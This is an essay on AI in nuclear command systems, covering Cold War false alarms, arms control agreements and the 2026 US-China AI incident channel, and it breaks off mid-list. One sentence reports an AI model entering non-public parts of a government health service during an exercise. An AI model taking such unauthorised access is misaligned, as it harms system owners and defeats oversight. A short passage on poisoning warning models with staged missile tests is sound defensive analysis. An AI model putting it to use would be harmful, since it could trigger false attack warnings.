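# Nuclear Arms Control as a Model for Regulating AI in Nuclear Command Systems

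## How nuclear weapons are commanded, where AI enters, and what arms control is

In nuclear arms control, potential enemies agree to limit their nuclear weapons or the ways they might use them. The United States and the Soviet Union practised it from the early 1960s while each planned for war with the other. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. Armed forces have been adopting artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, and some of it is likely to end up in or near the systems that control nuclear weapons. Diplomats and researchers who want rules for that use keep returning to the Cold War agreements because there are almost no other examples of rivals regulating machinery on which their survival depended.

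A nuclear command system, or NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that warn of attack, support a decision on nuclear use and carry orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them, so choices about AI have to be made now. The Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Most of what follows describes the American system, because far more is public about it than about any other.

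### From warning to order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and can do so without approval from any adviser, general or member of Congress (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). The rest of the command system exists to inform the president and transmit the president's decision. The table shows how the system would respond to a Russian missile attack, based on the sequence Blair (2019) reconstructed in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before becoming one of the system's best-known critics.

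| Minutes after launch | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | Infrared satellites see the missile's hot plume and send data to the warning centres |
| By 4 | Assessment | Duty teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | Advice | At medium or high confidence, officers alert the president and dial in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | Advice | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
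| 10 to 15 | Assessment | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | Decision | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | Order | The president proves his or her identity by code, and the Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 27 | Order | Crews check the message, unlock the missiles and fire them from their silos |
| 27 to 30 | | The first Russian warheads explode |

The duty teams work at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. They want two kinds of evidence before they commit themselves. A satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor, while a radar tracks the object itself, so something that causes a false reading in one should not cause a false reading in the other. The American term for this cross-check is dual phenomenology. But the president's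 briefing starts in the tenth minute, at about the time the radars begin to detect anything. A president in a hurry could therefore decide on satellite evidence alone, and Knight-Boyle also raises this possibility.

The president receives advice on a conference call that begins among duty officers and brings in more senior people as confidence rises. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may not join in time, and according to Blair they listen passively unless the president asks for their views. The prepared strike options are also in a book inside the briefcase that is kept near the president at all times; one former aide compared the simplified list to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may choose from the list, ask for something else if there is time, or wait. An order to fire is sent as a message half the length of a tweet, and nobody can recall the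 missiles after launch.

Blair's timeline gives the president about seven minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in response to an incoming attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than ten, the Nuclear Threat Initiative allows at most twelve, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three. These are reconstructions, since no president has ever gone through the process in earnest, and they vary with how much time each author deducts for assessing the warning and launching the missiles. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the flight time these estimates assume, which by any of them would leave the president almost no time to decide.

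The time pressure comes largely from the missile silos. An enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits for the first explosion may lose the missiles inside them. Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate that an attack is under way, before any warhead lands; American officials usually call the option launch under attack. It had critics inside the government from early on, though Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, recommended "fire on warning" in a 1968 history as the best answer to Soviet submarine missiles (National Security Archive, 2019). A critique from Jimmy Carter's administration, in the same collection, conceded that a president could decide in a few minutes but objected that policy should not force anyone to. In the autumn of 1979, William Odom, an officer on Carter's national security staff, wrote that warning systems were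 "just not good enough" to support the option, and that the American missiles would in any case hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019).

Defenders of prompt launch reply that it is only an option. A president who doubts the warning can wait, because submarines at sea and bombers in the air could retaliate later. Defenders also argue that advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. This reply holds when a false warning looks ambiguous, but some false warnings have looked quite clear.

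### Three false alarms

A sensor tuned never to miss a missile will also report things that are not missiles. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, written for the US Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conferences that American command posts held in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America and 69 more in the first half of 1980, besides some 3,700 routine ones. Only four incidents in those eighteen months rose to the next level, the threat assessment conference, and none to the last, which brings in the president. The Nautilus Institute (2026), reading a redacted STRATCOM instruction, found that the trade-off persists in warning for regional commands, which risks false alarms to gain time.

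On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's operations centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Simulated attack data from a test had got into the live display, and the system automatically sent the same picture to other command posts. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had reason to doubt it in less than a minute, because they also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memoranda for President Carter, puts the time to a firm verdict at under six minutes; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough that officers were sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear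 False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The press blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but after four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that its investigators could not reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might explain it.

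The second case began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States and, eighteen seconds later, more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD said by telephone that it had no launches to report. The display cleared, then filled with land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

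A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. NORAD continually tested its lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of those zeros to twos. When engineers ran the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the false missile counts reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message, added checks that the outgoing data matched the incoming, and gave its staff their first screen showing what they were sending to everyone else. After the 1979 alarm it also built a separate site for testing software, as GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes.

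One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), drawing on the memoirs of the former defence secretary Robert Gates, dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and so does the figure of 2,200, because the fault in June was turning zeros into twos, though the figure of 250 fits less well.

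The third alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American intercontinental missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. In later interviews he explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not trust it, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight glinting off high clouds, not rocket plumes.

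Petrov had less to go on than the Americans. Their direct feeds contradicted the false picture within a minute, but his radars could not yet have seen a real missile over the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence of a false alarm. Tensions were also high, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. His best argument was a belief about how an enemy would behave, which could have been wrong, since a small first salvo aimed at command posts is conceivable. He judged correctly, but his judgement is hard to write down as a procedure.

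The American cases reassured officials. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the president that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, however, argues that the same faults could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, and that officials who blame a chip or a tape avoid asking how they designed the system. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser at the time, complained of a "complacency" about false alerts that disturbed him. The record is consistent with both views, since people caught every error but did so in conditions that mostly favoured them.

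### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for nuclear retaliation that the National Security Archive describes as semi-automatic. Soviet leaders wanted insurance against a decapitating strike, an American attack that would kill the political leadership and cut communications with the missiles before anyone could order retaliation. If certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and no contact with political or military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

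Perimeter's machinery checked the conditions and relayed the launch order, with a handful of people between those two steps. Blair was uneasy when he learned of it, because it put launch orders in so few hands with so much automation around them. But a leader who is confident that retaliation will follow even after his own death has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, so Perimeter may have eased the pressure that launch on warning creates. Outsiders know little about how the system has changed since, and would need Russian records to find out. Perimeter matters to debates about AI because it shows that a nuclear power has already secretly automated part of the path from warning to launch, for reasons its planners considered prudent.

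### Where AI comes in

Most of the AI considered for nuclear command is machine learning, software that derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its proposed uses span the whole command system. Sensor fusion combines radar, satellite and other intelligence data into one picture; the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for such a tool in September 2026, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). For threat assessment, Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other proposed tools would compare a suspicious heat signature with those of known missiles or detect a failing sensor. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a June 2025 essay, adds maintenance, where AI would predict which part of a missile is about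 to fail, and planning, where it would choose a cruise missile's route or offer commanders courses of action. In communications, designers would like AI to route messages around damaged or jammed links.

It is unclear how much of this is in service. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. His view carries some weight because he is a retired general who once headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. A year later, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do just that. No government has said publicly which nuclear command tasks it gives to AI. Outsiders can document AI work on missile warning and intelligence, whose products reach nuclear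 commanders whether or not they are labeled nuclear.

All of these uses are decision support, in which software filters data, assesses a threat or proposes options, and a person decides. Launch authority is the power to make the launch decision, and no serious proposal would give that to a computer. Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. Congress added in its defence act for 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checks that a message comes from the command authorities. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

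AI that only supports a decision can still determine most of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical system with no people between the satellites and radars that collect the data and the high-confidence recommendation the president receives. The president makes the final choice, so the system meets the requirement for human control, but the president knows nothing about the attack except what the software reported. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, likewise expects the gravest risks to come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, more than from AI that can launch weapons itself.

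Automation bias makes this worse. People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, especially when they are tired, frightened or short of time, and a nuclear warning supplies all three conditions. A little arithmetic shows how a better machine could deepen the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system catches every attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, an alarm is then real about one time in a hundred:

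P(attack | alarm) = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

If AI cut false alarms tenfold, the chance that any given alarm was real would rise to about 9%. Ten alarms in eleven would still be false, but staff would see an alarm every 27 years instead of every three. They would have far less practice at questioning alarms and more reason to trust them.

Training data is also scarce, because nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. A model must learn to recognise one from test launches, satellite launches and simulations, but the false attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was itself a simulation. The 2025 essay concludes that an AI in charge of integrating the warning data would almost certainly have taken that incident for a real attack. This is probably too strong. The false data had corrupted NORAD's display, but the satellites and radars still detected no missiles, so software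 that compared the separate feeds could have found the mismatch as fast as the officers did. Software that received only the display data could not have found it. The outcome depends on where engineers place the AI and whether they leave an independent path around it.

An adversary can also corrupt a model's training through data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in the training data so that the model later misreads a particular pattern. In nuclear warning, the rival supplies much of that data by testing its own missiles, so it could in principle stage tests that train the other side's software on a false picture of an attack. Engineers might not find the flaw by inspecting the model, because they generally cannot work out its rules from its millions of parameters. Shanahan also worries about cascades, in which one model's small error becomes the next model's input and grows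 on its way up the chain of command.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether AI would give a president more time to decide. If AI cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the president could have three more minutes to think, which might do more for nuclear safety than any other measure. Critics doubt that leaders would keep the extra time. The Arms Control Association expects AI-enabled warfare to shorten the time for human judgement and to give commanders a set of options written by an algorithm. The time available also depends on the rival's AI. If it could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, it would threaten the forces that now allow a president to wait, and a state that fears losing those forces has a reason to fire sooner.

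There is a good case for some of these tools. Analysts may be unable to get through the growing volume of satellite and radar data in a crisis, and a program that flags a faulty sensor addresses a known cause of false alarms. Agahi makes both points but insists that humans judge the context, as Petrov did. The 2025 essay proposes a sensible way of sorting uses: the risk is lower where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, a clear standard exists for checking it, and operators can isolate the software if it fails. Predictive maintenance easily meets these conditions, while judging in three minutes whether an attack is under way meets almost none of them. Conventional programs and an extra screen dealt with the 1980 fault, which is a reason for some caution about what AI adds.

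### What arms control is

The standard definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. It covers every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that serves to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, or reduce the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Disarmament is only one means. An agreement that left every missile in place but made a false alarm less dangerous would count. An agreement to build more of something could also count if the additions were safer than what they replaced.

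Schelling argued that enemies can cooperate on such things because their conflict is not total. Each side may want to prevail over the other in Berlin or Taiwan, but both consider a nuclear war between them the worst outcome and would make concessions to avoid it. Accidents are the clearest case. A state that fires because of a broken chip destroys an enemy that had done nothing and then suffers the retaliation, and neither gains what it was fighting for. Each therefore has a selfish interest in the quality of the other's warning system. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) similarly presents U.S. agreements as a means of advancing American national security through deals with adversaries.

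After the November 1979 alarm, the two governments quarreled despite their shared interest in preventing such errors. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that "there should be no errors in such matters." He had good reason to worry. When reporters at the Pentagon asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might raise their own alert in turn, an official could answer only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good. Yet Washington replied to Brezhnev that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow complained that Washington had turned the matter into a polemic.

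Agreements between such rivals come in three main kinds. The first kind limits weapons by capping, banning or removing them, as New START did for American and Russian long-range forces. These limits are the most binding, and they need verification, a way for each party to check whether the other is complying. In practice this has meant satellites and sometimes inspectors. The second kind, confidence-building measures, leaves the weapons alone and reduces misunderstanding, for instance by giving notice of a missile test or keeping a crisis line open. Compliance is partly verifiable without extra arrangements, because a launch without notice is visible. The third kind, political statements, declares an intention and usually has neither legal force nor a means of verification. The best known is the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must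 never be fought. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders repeated it in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) treats hotlines and launch notifications as less formal than arms control, while Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control includes them. The broader definition is more useful here because few of the proposals for AI involve counting weapons. Less formal measures can still be hard to agree on. In 2026 the United States proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council notify one another of ballistic missile launches, but they had not agreed as of November. China reportedly gave Washington little notice of a submarine missile test that July.

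Some participants in the current debate about AI in nuclear command claim that the nuclear record is a usable model, which the history can test. The model is appealing because the hotlines and treaties addressed the same danger and involved several of the same states. The 2025 essay disputes the claim on verification, arguing that satellites could count silos and submarines but cannot see what a computer is running, and that even an inspector would have to read the code, which a determined cheat could disguise. If that is right, the model fails for any agreement that depends on checking, though perhaps not for those that governments keep because breaking them would endanger their own forces.

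The other claim is that AI is moving faster than diplomacy. The Arms Control Association holds that political, diplomatic and legislative responses "are failing to keep pace." Testing this requires measuring the lag between a technology's first test or deployment and the first agreement that limits it, then comparing the lag for AI with the lag for earlier nuclear technologies.

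## The 1963 hotline and later agreements on accidents and incidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to President John F. Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington. Soviet officials delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow on 26 October, where staff translated, encrypted and cabled it. The State Department received it in pieces that evening. Before Kennedy could reply, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with harder terms. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled giving his own coded reports to a Western Union bicycle messenger and hoping that he rode straight to the office. On 28 October Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on the radio because that was faster than any diplomatic channel.

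### A line that carried text

Diplomats had discussed better communications for years without result. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, begins with Soviet proposals against surprise attack in 1954. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both included a communications link between leaders in their draft treaties on general and complete disarmament, but Moscow would not separate it from the rest of its programme. After the Cuban missile crisis, a US paper of 12 December 1962 proposed measures that the two countries could adopt separately. Their delegations in Geneva signed a memorandum on the link on 20 June 1963. The fear was fresh, the equipment was cheap and neither side gave up a weapon, but taking the link out of the disarmament package probably mattered as much as any of these.

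The hotline that opened on 30 August 1963 was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. It connected Washington and Moscow by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Officials preferred writing because a leader speaking through an interpreter might be misheard or might answer before thinking. A written message gave both governments the same words and gave the recipient time to consult. Each government wrote in its own language and translated the messages it received. Text was also easier to encrypt than speech. Each country supplied the coding tapes for the messages it sent, so the two could share a secure line without revealing their military ciphers.

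The memorandum dealt mainly with the practical work of keeping the line running. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader, and an annex divided the costs and equipment between them. Compliance was easy to check because operators exchanged test messages every hour, so each side would soon notice if the other had stopped staffing the line.

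The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about the war that had broken out that morning between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The two exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Kosygin where they were going and why, since Soviet ships nearby would see them take off. FAS cites this kind of message as proof of the link's worth. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline was still useful then, because Johnson knew exactly what Kosygin had threatened and on what condition.

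Written messages suit a crisis that lasts six days, but the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were over in minutes, before two leaders could have exchanged a single translated page. The equipment also improved slowly. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which began working in January 1978. In May 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed adding facsimile machines, but this took until 1986.

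### Duties to report

The 1963 agreement did not require either government to use the hotline. The American paper of December 1962 argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance the situations that would justify a message. Over the next 25 years the two governments added specific duties to report, as the table shows.

| Agreement | What a party must report | To whom | When |
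|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | An unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems; in each case only if it could create a risk of nuclear war | The other government, mainly by hotline | Immediately |
| | Planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction | The other government | In advance, with no fixed period |
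| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Planned actions that endanger ships or aircraft | All mariners, by radio broadcast | As a rule, three to five days ahead |
| | Collisions and other incidents between the two navies | The other navy, through its attaché | No deadline |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | The ballistic missile launches already covered in 1971 and 1972 | The other side's centre | As in those agreements |
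| Launch notification, 1988 | Every launch of a land-based intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with its date, launch area and impact area | The other side's centre | At least 24 hours ahead |

The 1971 agreement grew out of a working group within the first talks on limiting strategic weapons, which opened in November 1969. It is the closest precedent for AI in nuclear command because one of its articles deals with faults and unexpected events in a warning system. The threshold is whether the event could start a war, so a party does not have to decide what kind of technical failure has occurred.

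Compliance with that article is almost impossible to check, because the event to be reported appears on a screen in the other side's bunker. The Soviet Union is not known to have told Washington about Petrov's false alarm of September 1983, which seems to be exactly what the article describes. The public learned of it only in the 1990s. The American alarm of November 1979 fits less well, because the sensors had detected no objects. A lawyer could argue that Washington therefore had no duty to notify Moscow, and could use the same argument to excuse silence about an AI program that had inferred an attack from ordinary data.

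Governments have been more forthcoming about accidents they could not hide. In October 1986 an explosion off Bermuda crippled the Soviet submarine K-219, which was carrying nuclear missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev informed Reagan the next day and assured him that the weapons would not explode. American forces were bound to notice a burning submarine in the Atlantic, and his government's silence about the Chernobyl reactor accident that April had already hurt Gorbachev.

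The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers moved routine notices off the leaders' hotline. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to study the idea in November 1985, their foreign ministers signed the agreement in September 1987, and the centers opened the following spring, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defense ministry. Staff on duty around the clock send standard forms to counterparts who expect them. The 1988 agreement extended the notice requirement to all long-range ballistic missile launches, including those that stay within a country's own territory, and satellites can be used to check compliance. The practice has continued through periods of very poor relations. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

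Advance notice of a launch also has to reach the crews watching the radar. Norway warned its neighbours weeks before it launched a large research rocket in January 1995, but the warning never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile from the Norwegian Sea, and Boris Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase from which a Russian president can authorise a nuclear launch.

In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres to software, agreeing to use them for questions about cyber incidents that seemed to come from the other's territory. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Adding cyber incidents took little time because the rooms, staff and encryption already existed. But the warning did not lead to a shared view of what had happened. Moscow denied responsibility, and no sensor could settle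 the question the way a satellite can show whether a missile has been launched.

### Incidents at sea

Until 1972, American and Soviet warships routinely harassed each other by cutting across each other's bows, aiming guns and shining searchlights into each other's bridges. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the American carrier *Essex*. Both navies saw that a captain might start a fight that neither government wanted. The Soviet Union agreed to talks in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

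The Incidents at Sea Agreement mostly regulates behaviour. Ships must keep clear of the other side's formations, and neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships or aircraft. Officers of the two navies meet every year to review the past year's incidents. The agreement needs no separate verification system, since both crews are present at every incident and can bring photographs to the annual meeting.

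Published figures are incomplete, but American naval officials reported a marked fall in serious incidents, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reached the same conclusion in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). It is harder to say how much the agreement contributed, because it came at the height of détente, when both governments wanted calm, and because the growing Soviet navy had more ships at risk. The best evidence that the agreement helped comes from the early 1980s, when détente had collapsed. The naval meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and harassment did not return to the level of the 1960s. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation, however. In February 1988 Soviet ships acting on orders bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to be there. The agreement probably deserves credit for part of the fall, chiefly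 the drop in incidents caused by reckless captains.

As with these incidents, neither government wants a war over a fault in a warning system, but only one side witnesses the fault. The American navy could contradict a false Soviet account of a collision, while nobody outside the warning center can dispute what its staff say about a program's output.

### An unopened centre and unanswered calls

The most ambitious plan for sharing warning data grew out of engineers' fears in the late 1990s that computers would misread the year 2000 and that warning systems might go blank or show false attacks. For several weeks around New Year 2000, Russian officers watched American warning data alongside Americans at a base in Colorado. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to make this cooperation permanent at a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Officers of both countries would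 have seen launch data from both warning systems there and could have asked each other about anything unusual.

The permanent centre never opened. The two governments argued over taxes on the equipment and over who would pay if someone was hurt, and as relations soured, neither cared enough to settle these small disputes. Unlike the temporary centre, the permanent one had no known danger to guard against and no fixed date to meet.

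American officials have had trouble getting their Chinese counterparts to answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American officials tried for hours to reach a senior Chinese officer. The two militaries agreed on a Defense Telephone Link in 2008. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained that such hotlines rang for hours in empty rooms. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

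Chinese officers may lack the authority to speak before the party leadership has decided on a position. Some Chinese strategists also object to a crisis line on principle, arguing that it encourages American ships and aircraft to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. The Soviet Union had similar reasons to resent American patrols and used its hotline anyway, but only after coming close to nuclear war over Cuba, and China and the United States have had no comparable crisis.

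### The September 2026 channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He had just met China's vice premier, He Lifeng. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, the two countries' main dispute over AI. In December 1962, American negotiators had similarly kept the hotline separate from disarmament.

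The two governments reached a very short agreement within the week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives their nearly identical texts, which provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House text uses "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term, although Beijing did not use it. The difference may be only branding, but it could matter if someone later has to decide whether a modest program that classifies missile tracks falls under an agreement on super intelligence.

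Bessent explained some of the American view in a speech on 10 November. He described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary listed none of this.

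Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month and discussed AI. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Public accounts of the meeting do not explain how the incident channel will work.

It is also unclear what counts as an incident. American officials have mentioned incidents that "could affect national security" and "serious" ones involving a country's own models, but neither phrase is specific enough for a duty officer to act on. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether to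 notify Beijing of such a case, since a private company's software had broken into a government system, but the government was neither American nor Chinese and the harm seems to have been slight. EconoTimes also cites the writer Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria for giving notice, or a shared idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

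Nuclear warning may not be either government's main concern. An essay from CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends starting with misuse by non-state actors, such as cyberattacks and AI-assisted biological weapons, as the easiest area for early cooperation. Terrorists with a pathogen threaten both countries, and the two governments can discuss that threat without revealing anything about their missiles.

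### Lonergan's argument

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that people should not judge such a channel as arms control. The dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, which she describes as voluntary and non-binding. She writes that they would not slow AI development in China or the United States or alter the balance between the two, and neither provides for verification or enforcement. The two countries are racing each other in military AI but also worry about how it might affect decisions on nuclear weapons, and Lonergan thinks such measures suit governments in that position.

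This is partly a matter of definition. Schelling and Halperin would have counted the channel as arms control, and Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". But the practical advice behind Lonergan's distinction is sound, because people who expect arms control ask for things the channel cannot deliver. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the talks to place limits on both countries' AI. It also cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who wants the two governments to define red lines for cyber operations, military escalation and the theft of models. The essay treats both aims as out of reach in the next phase.

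The words "voluntary" and "non-binding" in Lonergan's category are misleading. The Cold War agreements on accidents, incidents at sea and missile launches were binding under international law and required the parties to notify each other. The September statements announce that a channel will exist, but neither government has said publicly that it must use it.

The new channel shares some features with the older ones. Leaders endorsed it and kept it separate from the trade dispute, and it comes with a dialogue that could serve the same purpose as the annual naval meetings. It has no public equivalent of the 1963 memorandum's provisions for keeping the line working and getting messages to the leader. It also has no agreed rule for when to use it. A leaders' hotline can do without one because a president can judge when a war is serious enough to send a message, but a duty officer deciding whether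 to report a software fault needs a rule. The 1971 threshold, a risk of nuclear war, would serve better than a technical definition of AI.

The wrong people may also be leading the AI talks. Navies ran the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and their officers had a professional interest in avoiding collisions. A treasury secretary has led the American side of the AI talks, while the armed forces are responsible for nuclear warning. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that at the same September summit, the two countries promised to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. That memorandum might be a better place to address faults in warning systems.

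In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose separate subgroups for military and civilian matters, with military AI discussed through existing defence channels. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks between the two countries last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. They would start with shared definitions and routine exchanges of information, then add procedures for notifying each other and conducting joint reviews after an incident. The 1998 agreement is a somewhat discouraging model, since calls still went unanswered in 2001.

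### What a notice of an AI fault would contain

Civilian rules show what a full incident report looks like. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a timeline, the harm done, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective steps and an analysis of the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Companies have between two and fifteen days to file, depending on severity. A president facing a missile warning may have seven minutes. A nuclear notice would therefore need two parts, a short form sent at once and a fuller account later. The short form might contain:

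- the time the fault began, and whether it is over
- what the system wrongly indicated, such as missiles approaching from the recipient's territory
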